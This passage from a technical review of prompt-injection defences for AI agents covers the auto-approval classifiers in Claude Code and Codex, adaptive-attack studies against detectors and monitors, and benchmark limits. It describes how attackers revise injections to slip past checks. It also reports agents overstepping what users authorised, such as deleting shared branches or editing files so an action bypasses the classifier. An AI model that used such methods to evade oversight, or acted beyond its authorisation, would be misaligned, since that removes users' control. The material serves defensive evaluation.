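Vague requests cause the opposite error, in which an attack looks like a reasonable part of the task. He and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its text up to 200 times on 61 AgentDojo cases, with AttriGuard on its strictest setting. The attacks succeeded in 6.56 per cent of cases with Gemini and 9.84 per cent with Llama, compared with 81.97 per cent against MELON with Gemini. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that the site had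 more information, and an agent working on a research task might reasonably visit it.

Long tasks also give AttriGuard more chances to block a call by mistake. With Llama, utility fell by about 20 per cent on AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

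## How well does interception work in deployed coding agents?

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both use a second model to approve or block tool calls that a user would otherwise have to review. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Code's check caught many more dangerous commands than people did. It did much worse in an independent test where users made vague requests and the agent went slightly too far. Claude Code's results against prompt injection are excellent, but the models themselves seem to account for most of this.

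### What auto mode checks

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Some users stopped reading the requests closely, and others turned them off. In auto mode, classifiers decide instead. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and gave all users access on 10 July.

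Auto mode intercepts both tool results and tool calls. A probe scans each tool result for text meant to take over the agent. If it finds any, it leaves the text in the result but adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for.

For tool calls, Claude Code has three tiers:

- Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do calls that the user's own narrow rules allow.
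- Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
- All other calls go to the transcript classifier, including shell commands, web requests, MCP tools and the launch of subagents.

Many users have rules that allow, for example, any command starting with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, so auto mode ignores it and sends those commands to the classifier.

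The classifier has two stages, and in March both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage outputs only "block" or "allow", and its prompt instructs it to block when in doubt. If it outputs "block", the second stage reasons about the same input before making the final decision. Most calls pass the first stage and skip this slower step.

When the classifier blocks a call, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer approach and not work around the block. After 3 consecutive denials or 20 in one session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user, or stops if it is running without one.

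Subagents need extra checks because a subagent treats the main agent's instruction as the user's message, so any task would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the subagent starts and can refuse it. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the results.

### Why the classifier doesn't read tool results

The transcript classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because the agent might argue that a dangerous action is safe or that the user has already approved it. It also removes tool results so that instructions planted in them can't reach the classifier directly. AgentVisor's judge gets short summaries of earlier results, but this classifier originally got no information from them.

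Anthropic tested two alternatives. When the classifier also read the agent's prose and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of real dangerous actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

The main drawback of this design is that the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback in return for better protection against injections.

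In the mailbox example, the probe might flag the hostile message, but the agent would still read it. If the agent then tried to email the payroll file, the classifier should block the email, because the user had asked only for a summary and one of the classifier's standard rules forbids sending internal data to outsiders. In the ToolFence example, though, the classifier could not detect the false address for the accountant, because the real address also comes from a tool result.

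### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic measured the classifier on three sets of actions:

| System | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The remaining false alarms rarely ruin a task because the agent can usually find another way to do it.

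The 17 per cent figure is the miss rate for overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but does more than the user authorised, such as deleting branches on a shared server when the user may have meant only local ones. These actions involve no attacker, so the figure isn't a miss rate for prompt injection. It is also imprecise, because it represents about nine misses out of 52, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

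The synthetic data thefts are closer to what an attacker would want, and many of them disguise the command, but they test only whether the classifier recognises a harmful call, not how often an injection would get the agent to make one.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't approved a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's prompt but found no version that did more good than harm.

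Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later two-week project in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

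### How carefully do people review commands?

By August 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. But they rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they look more closely at a plan than at the next command in a long series. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research company. They worked on a coding task, and in each session Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

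The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The published counts imply the following overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If both the tester and auto mode had reviewed every command, they would have stopped only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

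The study probably underestimates how careful developers are at work. The testers used an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't destroy their own code or expose their employer's data. The test may also have been fairly easy for the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command that replaces an ordinary one probably has little to do with the user's request. Overeager actions arise from the task and are harder to judge. The comparison gives no false-positive rate for either side, and the commands didn't come from prompt injections.

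Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to assess how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

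In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent evidence on prompt injection.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex normally works in a sandbox, which restricts the files it can change and the network connections it can make. It requests approval for actions outside those limits. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent instead of the user answers these requests.

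*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automatic review with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

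| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it reviews | Those outside the safe-tool list, the user's allow rules and in-project edits | Those that need approval, mainly to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages and tool calls, plus some added context | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |
| Limit on denials | 3 consecutive or 20 in a session | 3 consecutive or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

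OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer can also look up missing context, although it rarely does. This lets it check whether an address came from the user's contacts, which Claude Code's classifier can't do from its transcript. But an instruction planted in a tool result can also reach the reviewer.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of requests that users had approved. That is a weak measure of false alarms, since people approve almost everything. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The denial rate for injections fell to 90.2 per cent when the team included ones that delete or tamper with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that when the reviewer allowed these, it was mostly because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that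 researchers often agreed.

The tests covered only actions that reached the reviewer. If an injection makes Codex damage files it is already allowed to edit, those edits need no approval and never reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

### The Trajectory Labs test

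Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test both products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The attack texts had originally targeted an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

| Product and models | Attack success rate without the check | Attack success rate with the check |
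|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code has the lower attack success rates, but the test is weak evidence of how well auto mode works, because there were almost no attacks left for it to stop. If the 0.09 per cent average covers the same three models, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

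Codex's approval mode made a much larger difference, preventing about 69 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Part of this reduction came from the sandbox, because the comparison was with Full Access mode, which has neither sandbox nor reviewer. The attack success rate was still 5.83 per cent. It would have been about 0.1 per cent if the reviewer had denied 99.3 per cent of the harmful actions, as it did in OpenAI's tests. Some attacks may have used actions that didn't need approval, and others may have misled the reviewer.

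The comparison between the products has other limits. Both used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks, where those safeguards might have helped. The test used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

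The zero also needs careful interpretation, because the 720 attempts were ten tries at each of 72 scenarios. A model that detects a trick once will probably detect it on the other nine tries too. Repeats help find attacks that work only occasionally, but they don't test how the model would handle a new trick.

A standard formula adjusts the number of attempts for this similarity:

*n* = 720 / (1 + 9ρ)

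Here *n* is the equivalent number of independent attempts, and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true attack success rate is about 3/*n*.

| Correlation between repeats (ρ) | Equivalent independent attempts | Upper limit on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 720 | 0.4% |
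| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 (identical) | 72 | 4.2% |

Even these limits apply only to attacks like those tested. In August 2026, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported successful injections against Opus 5 in auto mode in 60 to 80 per cent of runs, based on only five runs of each version of the attack. Some commentators don't count this as prompt injection, because the model never followed an instruction from the attacker. In a few runs, Claude detected the attack and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

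Anthropic didn't treat the report as a vulnerability. It replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that users should rely on isolation and network limits for security. A reader who sees an attack success rate of zero might expect much stronger protection than Anthropic claims.

### Ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also has other people's jobs with similar names. Other requests involved deleting stored files and old branches, or restarting services. For each request, fixed rules defined exactly what the user had authorised.

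The agent, running on Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes:

| Changes counted | Unauthorised changes allowed | Authorised changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Changes the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits the classifier never saw | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

File edits inside the project made up 36.8 per cent of all changes, and auto mode allows these without running the classifier. For example, when the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs. This bypassed the classifier, which would have reviewed the command, although the agent wasn't trying to avoid the check.

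The classifier also missed most of the unauthorised changes it did check. Anthropic says auto mode should block, for example, a bulk deletion after a request to "clean up old branches" and a cancellation based on a guess at which job the user means by "cancel my job". In tests by Ji and colleagues, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions and 17 of 32 unauthorised job changes.

Many of these errors probably occur because the classifier is designed not to read tool results, where the names and owners of jobs usually appear. A command that deletes many things at once looks risky by itself, but a command that cancels one job looks ordinary even if the job belongs to someone else. The miss rate was 94.4 per cent when the user named a single target and 77.6 per cent when the request covered the widest range, although the mix of tasks accounts for part of this difference.

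Auto mode also mistakenly blocked 34.8 per cent of authorised changes to production systems and other shared resources, where the stakes were higher, compared with 9.2 per cent of authorised changes elsewhere. Overall, the agent completed 32.8 per cent of tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no permission checks.

The test deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent. It also made file edits unusually powerful, because the job list was simulated and editing a local list wouldn't normally cancel a job on a real cluster. The gap matters more in projects where files do control live systems, such as those that configure a company's servers. Another Claude model labelled the changes, and a person agreed with 44 of 50 sampled labels. The test involved no attacker, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode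 stops a prompt injection.

Developers can partly close this gap with ordinary rules. Anthropic says Claude Code applies "deny" and "ask" rules before the classifier, so a project can require approval for changes to particular files. Codex has a similar gap, because Auto-review doesn't check edits to files the agent already has permission to change.

### Commands the user asked for

A check based on the user's wishes offers little protection if the user asks for something harmful. *Ajar* (2026), a study of several agent defences, tested auto mode by putting instructions for tool calls in the system prompt and recording auto mode's decisions. When the same instructions were in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. That makes sense when the user is honest, but not when the user is attempting a jailbreak.

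Anthropic has since described one category of action, sending code or secrets to outsiders, that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. A user can still do this by leaving auto mode or running the command by hand. The rule is more useful against prompt injection, where the user isn't trying to bypass it.

An honest user can also ask for a command without knowing everything it does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such cases that auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to run a deployment tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In the other, a command to update a database also deleted three tables. Both commands matched the user's request exactly, and nothing in their text indicated the damage.

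The study's own system first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the reviewing model a short report of what changed. In the database case, the report showed that the file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough reason to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update the user needed. This approach could also help with some injections, because a disguised command still has visible effects when it runs. It is harder to use for emails and payments, which a sandbox can't reproduce unless the developer builds a realistic substitute.

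### Changes since the tests

Anthropic has continued to tighten auto mode. By August, the classifier also received the project's state before commands that could discard unsaved work, and checked whether code was going to a public or private repository. Version 2.1.257, released on 1 September, stopped automatically approving fetching a cloud server's credentials, bypassing network limits, or accessing other customers' systems unless the user's settings mark these actions as expected. It also asks the user before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders.

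Version 2.1.259 added an option for unattended agents. It refuses any action that would need a person's approval, while auto mode still decides the others. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* notes that the release notes don't say whether any of these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. The tests by Trajectory Labs and by Ji and colleagues used earlier versions, so their rates may no longer apply.

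Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans in August, and since version 2.1.283 new terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

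According to Anthropic's documentation, a project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode. If it could, someone could share a malicious project that switched users from manual approval to auto mode when they opened it.

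## Do catch rates hold against attackers who adapt?

Catch rates mostly do not hold for checks that read text. When an automated attacker could keep revising its text, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in at least 71 per cent of cases with each of four detectors in place, including one that had stopped every static attack. Most of the checks on tool calls that researchers have tested this way held up much better, but there have been few such tests, and one check failed badly.

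### Why static scores mislead

A check's developers usually know the attacks in a static test, or similar ones, and may have trained the check on them. A high score may then only mean that the check recognises familiar phrases, which a real attacker can avoid.

An attack success rate can also be low because the model itself resists the attack. *AutoDojo* found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3 per cent of cases with no defence. Almost any defence added to that model would therefore appear to work against that attack.

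### One per cent, a hundred times

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts and 63 per cent after 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Someone who can send 100 emails to an agent that resists 99 per cent of attacks would therefore probably get at least one through.

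Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are harder to attack than others and a trick that fails once will often fail again. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. An adaptive attack tool succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38 per cent after ten, which is close to the actual figure, and 99 per cent after a hundred, which is far above it.

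The formula also doesn't account for what an attacker learns from each failure. Jain, Hartmann and Li measured this in *Adaptive Adversaries* (ICML 2026), using a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each scenario, one model attacks another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker keeps a record of its attempts and the responses, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests.

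In the first round, attacks succeeded in none of the contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and in 1.0 per cent of those against Gemini. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 per cent, and they were still rising. (In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3 to 19.0 per cent, which the newer text revises.)

Repetition alone could explain a rise of this size, since 15 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success 14 per cent of the time. But a separate experiment on three scenarios shows that learning mattered. An attacker with a record of its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 without the record, though it had 15 attempts per contest in both cases.

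The team revised its scenarios partly so that attacks would succeed over several rounds, which may have kept the first-round rates low. The defending models had no tools or added guardrails, so the results show how retries affect a model but don't measure any hook.

When the defender also had a memory of earlier rounds, the same attacker's success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 per cent. A hook could give a check similar information by keeping a record of flagged messages across sessions.

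### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025, accepted for USENIX Security 2026) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and used gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search run by a language model, and human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

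Six of the twelve are checks that a hook could run. Four are detectors that score a tool result: ProtectAI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The fifth, MELON, compares the tool calls from two runs of the agent. The sixth, Data Sentinel, tests whether a piece of text stops a model from completing a dummy task. The team tested Data Sentinel on text-processing tasks without tools, and the attacks got past it every time.

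For the other five, the team ran the search on 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts at each. After each attempt, the search received the agent's output and, for the detectors, the verdict and confidence score. The table also includes spotlighting, because a hook can add its markers to a tool result. "Median attempts" is calculated only from the cases in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: median attempts | GPT-5 Mini: static attack | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini: median attempts |
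|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% | 110 |

With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, whatever the defence, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in 75 per cent of cases. A developer who ran only the static test would wrongly conclude that the model needed no protection. With ProtectAI's detector, the search succeeded in 81 per cent of cases. The team left out some attack goals for this detector only, so the higher rate doesn't show that the detector helped the attacker.

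The rates above 90 per cent come from the less resistant models. No rate for GPT-5 Mini exceeds 81 per cent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the GPT-5 Mini rate, but they didn't test this.

Knowing about the defence helped the attacker. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76 per cent of cases when the attacker was not told that MELON was there, and in 95 per cent when the attacker fully knew how it worked.

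Human attackers did better still in a competition the team ran, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The competitors and the search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours people, because many of them could try each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the people who attempted all 29, the most successful succeeded in 75 per cent.

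### What the attacker needs to know

An earlier study gave its attackers even more information. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, Findings of NAACL 2025) tested eight defences on two small open models, giving attackers the prompts and the weights of the agent's model and any model in the defence. On 100 cases from InjecAgent, attacks succeeded more than half the time against each defence.

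Three of the eight were detectors on tool results. ProtectAI's detector caught 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1 per cent of the adapted ones with one agent and 10 per cent with the other. A second detector, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, caught 65 per cent of machine-optimised attacks that were not optimised to evade it and 1 per cent of those that were.

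These catch rates are a better measure of the detectors than the overall success rates. The original attacks succeeded only 9 per cent of the time against the Llama agent with no defence, so the optimisation must also have made the injections more effective against the agent itself. The study didn't measure false alarms or test combinations of defences.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* suggests that attackers may not need a model's weights, which most of them don't have for commercial models. Against a small open model with no defence, a search that used only the agent's responses succeeded in 45.2 per cent of cases, compared with 24.1 per cent for a method that used the weights. But the attacker did need access to the target, because injections developed on small open models didn't work on GPT-5.

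A search aimed directly at GPT-5 had an attack success rate of about 5 per cent, or 30 per cent when success in any of four attempts counted. If each attempt succeeded 5 per cent of the time, four attempts would succeed at most 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers must have counted attempts differently for the two figures.

The adaptive attacker in *AutoDojo* has much less information. It doesn't know which defence is in place and sees only how often each text succeeded. A language model then rewrites the text, six times in all. Against GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attack success rate from 0 to 28.0 per cent with PIGuard, from 7.2 to 15.4 per cent with ProtectAI's detector, and from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent with DataFilter, a model that removes injected text from tool results. The attack success rate with the Sanitizer also rose, from 0 to 30 per cent, when its own developers attacked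 it.

The protection depended heavily on how much of the task the user specified. When the user specified the whole task, attacks got past PIGuard in 17.3 per cent of cases. When the user told the agent to do whatever an outside document said, such as everything on a to-do list, the rate was 54.2 per cent. The planted text can then pass for content the user wanted the agent to act on, so it doesn't have to look like an instruction to the agent.

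### Checks on tool calls

These results apply only partly to tool calls. Nasr and colleagues tested one check that compares tool calls, MELON. None of the eight defences in the study by Zhan and colleagues checked tool calls, and the models in the ICML benchmark had no tools.

Rewording helps an attacker less against a check on tool calls than against a check on text. The attacker must either reach the goal through permitted calls or influence a model that writes the rules or judges the calls.

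The table shows adaptive tests of four such checks. AttriGuard's figures come from its developers, and its two rates cover different sets of cases. The tests used different models and attackers, so the results can't be used to rank the checks.

| Check | Agent's model | What the attacker could do | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 800 attempts, with the agent's output | 0% | 89% |
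| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 200 revisions | 0% | 6.56% |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | Six revisions, with only a count of successes | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | GPT-4o-mini | Six revisions, with only a count of successes | – | 7.7% |
| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B | One template written with Progent in mind | 4.2% | 2.6% |

DRIFT limits the agent to a plan based on the user's request and uses a model to look for instructions that conflict with that request. *AutoDojo* found that its attacks generally worked better against defences with a learned component like this. Attack success rates against DRIFT more than doubled on every model tested, though they stayed below 10%.

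Progent, the rule system by Shi and colleagues, has the most evidence behind it. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces, and repeated the study three times. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time. Progent reduced this to 4.2 per cent for the standard attack and 2.6 per cent for an attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's rules. Narisetty and colleagues report that Shi's team found attack success rates of 0.5 to 4.2 per cent in its own adaptive tests with GPT-4o.

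The lower rate for the adaptive attack isn't reassuring, because it suggests the attack was weak. The researchers think disguising the request also made the agent less likely to act on it. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, and they describe the result as preliminary. They didn't test an attack that uses only calls the rules already permit, but they name that test as the next experiment.

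*AutoDojo* also tested two systems that track where data comes from. ROPE lets a sensitive argument through only if it can trace the value to the user. CaMeL uses the user's request to plan the agent's steps and the flow of data, then checks each call against that plan. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall but reduced utility more than any other on four of the five models. According to *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), CaMeL's own developers reported a smaller loss, with CaMeL solving 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks and an undefended agent solving 84 per cent.

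Vague requests weakened Progent, DRIFT and ROPE less than they weakened the detectors. Attacks on each of the three succeeded at most 11 per cent of the time, even when the user left the choice of action to an outside document. Progent and DRIFT often limit the agent to read-only tools for such a request, which blocks the planted action but in many of these tasks would also block the action the user wanted.

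Most of the figures for fixed rules in earlier sections come from static attacks, which aren't adapted to the defense. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with six injection strategies from earlier work. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, uses AgentDojo unchanged. The judges in deployed coding agents have also had little public testing against adaptive attacks, although Johann Rehberger's August 2026 report describes injections that got past Claude Code's auto mode.

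### Is a filter still worth having?

Defenders of filters reply that a check doesn't have to stop every attacker to be useful. Nasr and colleagues partly agree. They write that detectors are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated attacks, but that adding more of them doesn't solve the underlying problem.

Their data give a rough idea of how much work a filter adds for an attacker. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before a success rose from 13 with no defence to between 21 and 46 with a detector. With GPT-5 Mini, it went from 58 to between 45 and 82. These medians exclude searches that never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the extra effort. Even so, doubling or tripling the number of attempts would hardly slow an automated attacker that can query the agent freely.

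A lower success rate could matter more to a person who has to write each attempt. In one challenge of the human competition, 11.1 per cent of submissions (about one in 9) succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with 0.4 per cent (about one in 250) with MELON on. MELON reduced the rate for five of the six model settings in that challenge and slightly increased it for the sixth.

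An adaptive attacker's chance of success depends heavily on where they can practise. If they test each version on the victim's own agent, a hook that logs blocked messages could alert the security team long before the hundredth attempt. But ProtectAI's detector, PIGuard and Prompt Guard are all public, so an attacker can run the same detector privately and send only the version that passes. Practice helps more if the attacker also has access to the same agent. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attack sequences, the attacks worked again in 67.2 per cent of trials on the same model, but in only 11.8 per cent on a different model.

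Anthropic's 2026 jailbreak classifiers did well against people who adapted their attacks, but they cover only a narrow set of weapons topics. Injected instructions are harder to detect because almost any ordinary action can be harmful if the wrong person asks for it.

A filter must also stop enough attacks to justify its false alarms. ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard each reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's utility from 74.23 to 39.18 per cent. Prompt Guard lowered utility by only about two percentage points but barely reduced the success of either the static or the adaptive attack.

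### Problems with the benchmarks

Many of the static scores come from AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues, who created the benchmark, called its attacks "relatively simple" in 2024 and expected others to add stronger ones. Nasr and colleagues say that existing defences quickly beat the included attacks. They left out AgentDojo's banking tasks because they considered them less realistic. In their competition, human judges had to settle appeals because the automatic grading sometimes failed.

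Some faults affect utility instead. Cases that no agent could complete, such as the overwritten bill in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, lower every defence's utility under attack.

Other cases don't show which defence works better. In the tests by Narisetty and colleagues, no attack on the Workspace tasks succeeded, even without a defence. In the run they examined, the injected text reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question about appointments. The model could achieve three of the six attack goals when the researchers asked for them directly, so lack of ability explains only some of the failures. The researchers think a small model tends to keep to its task when the task only involves reading.

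Nasr and colleagues didn't attack CaMeL or Tool Filter, which plan every step in advance, because in most of their cases the plan doesn't depend on outside text and the attack is bound to fail. They suggest testing such defences on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. Those are also the tasks where these defences are most likely to block something the user wanted.

A low attack success rate in an adaptive test may only mean that the attacker was weak. In a few places, the adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo* did worse than the static one, partly because the benchmark requires each new text to differ from the starting texts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found that more capable attacking models wrote more effective injections, and that some models with safety training refused to write any. A developer who relies on an adaptive score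 therefore needs to know which model wrote the attacks, and should repeat the test when a stronger one becomes available.

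## What do checks cost, and what is gained by combining them?

For a check on tool results, false alarms are usually the biggest drawback, because injections are rare. Delay matters less if fixed rules handle most actions and a language model evaluates only the rest. A second check can stop most of the attacks that get past the first, but it helps much less if both analyze the same text in the same way.

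### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 tool results, 10 of which contain an injection. A detector catches 90 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless results. It would find 9 injections and also flag about 500 harmless results, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be real. These numbers are illustrative, but several detectors in earlier sections had far higher false-positive rates.

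If π is the share of results that contain an injection, *r* is the share of injections the detector catches and *f* is its false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Catching more injections hardly helps here, because about 98 in 100 alarms would be false even if the detector found all 10. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or 9 false alarms in 100,000 results.

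A small test can't demonstrate such a low rate. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports that its classifier flagged none of 110 harmless tool results, but the 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 2.7 per cent, or 2,700 false alarms in 100,000 results. To show a rate below 0.009 per cent, a developer would need to test about 33,000 harmless results without a false alarm.

### How common are injections?

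The best public figures on how common injections are cover web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million, compared with 100 per million in the example above. At 8 per million, the detector in that example would raise nearly 700 false alarms for every injection it found.

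The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only known phrases. However, many of the injections weren't meant to harm users. Some site owners wanted to protect their content or identify AI crawlers. The 9,676 pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on which sites it visits.

More than half of the phrase matches were not injections. The same words appear in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection, so an agent that does security research would probably trigger many more false alarms than one that compares hotels.

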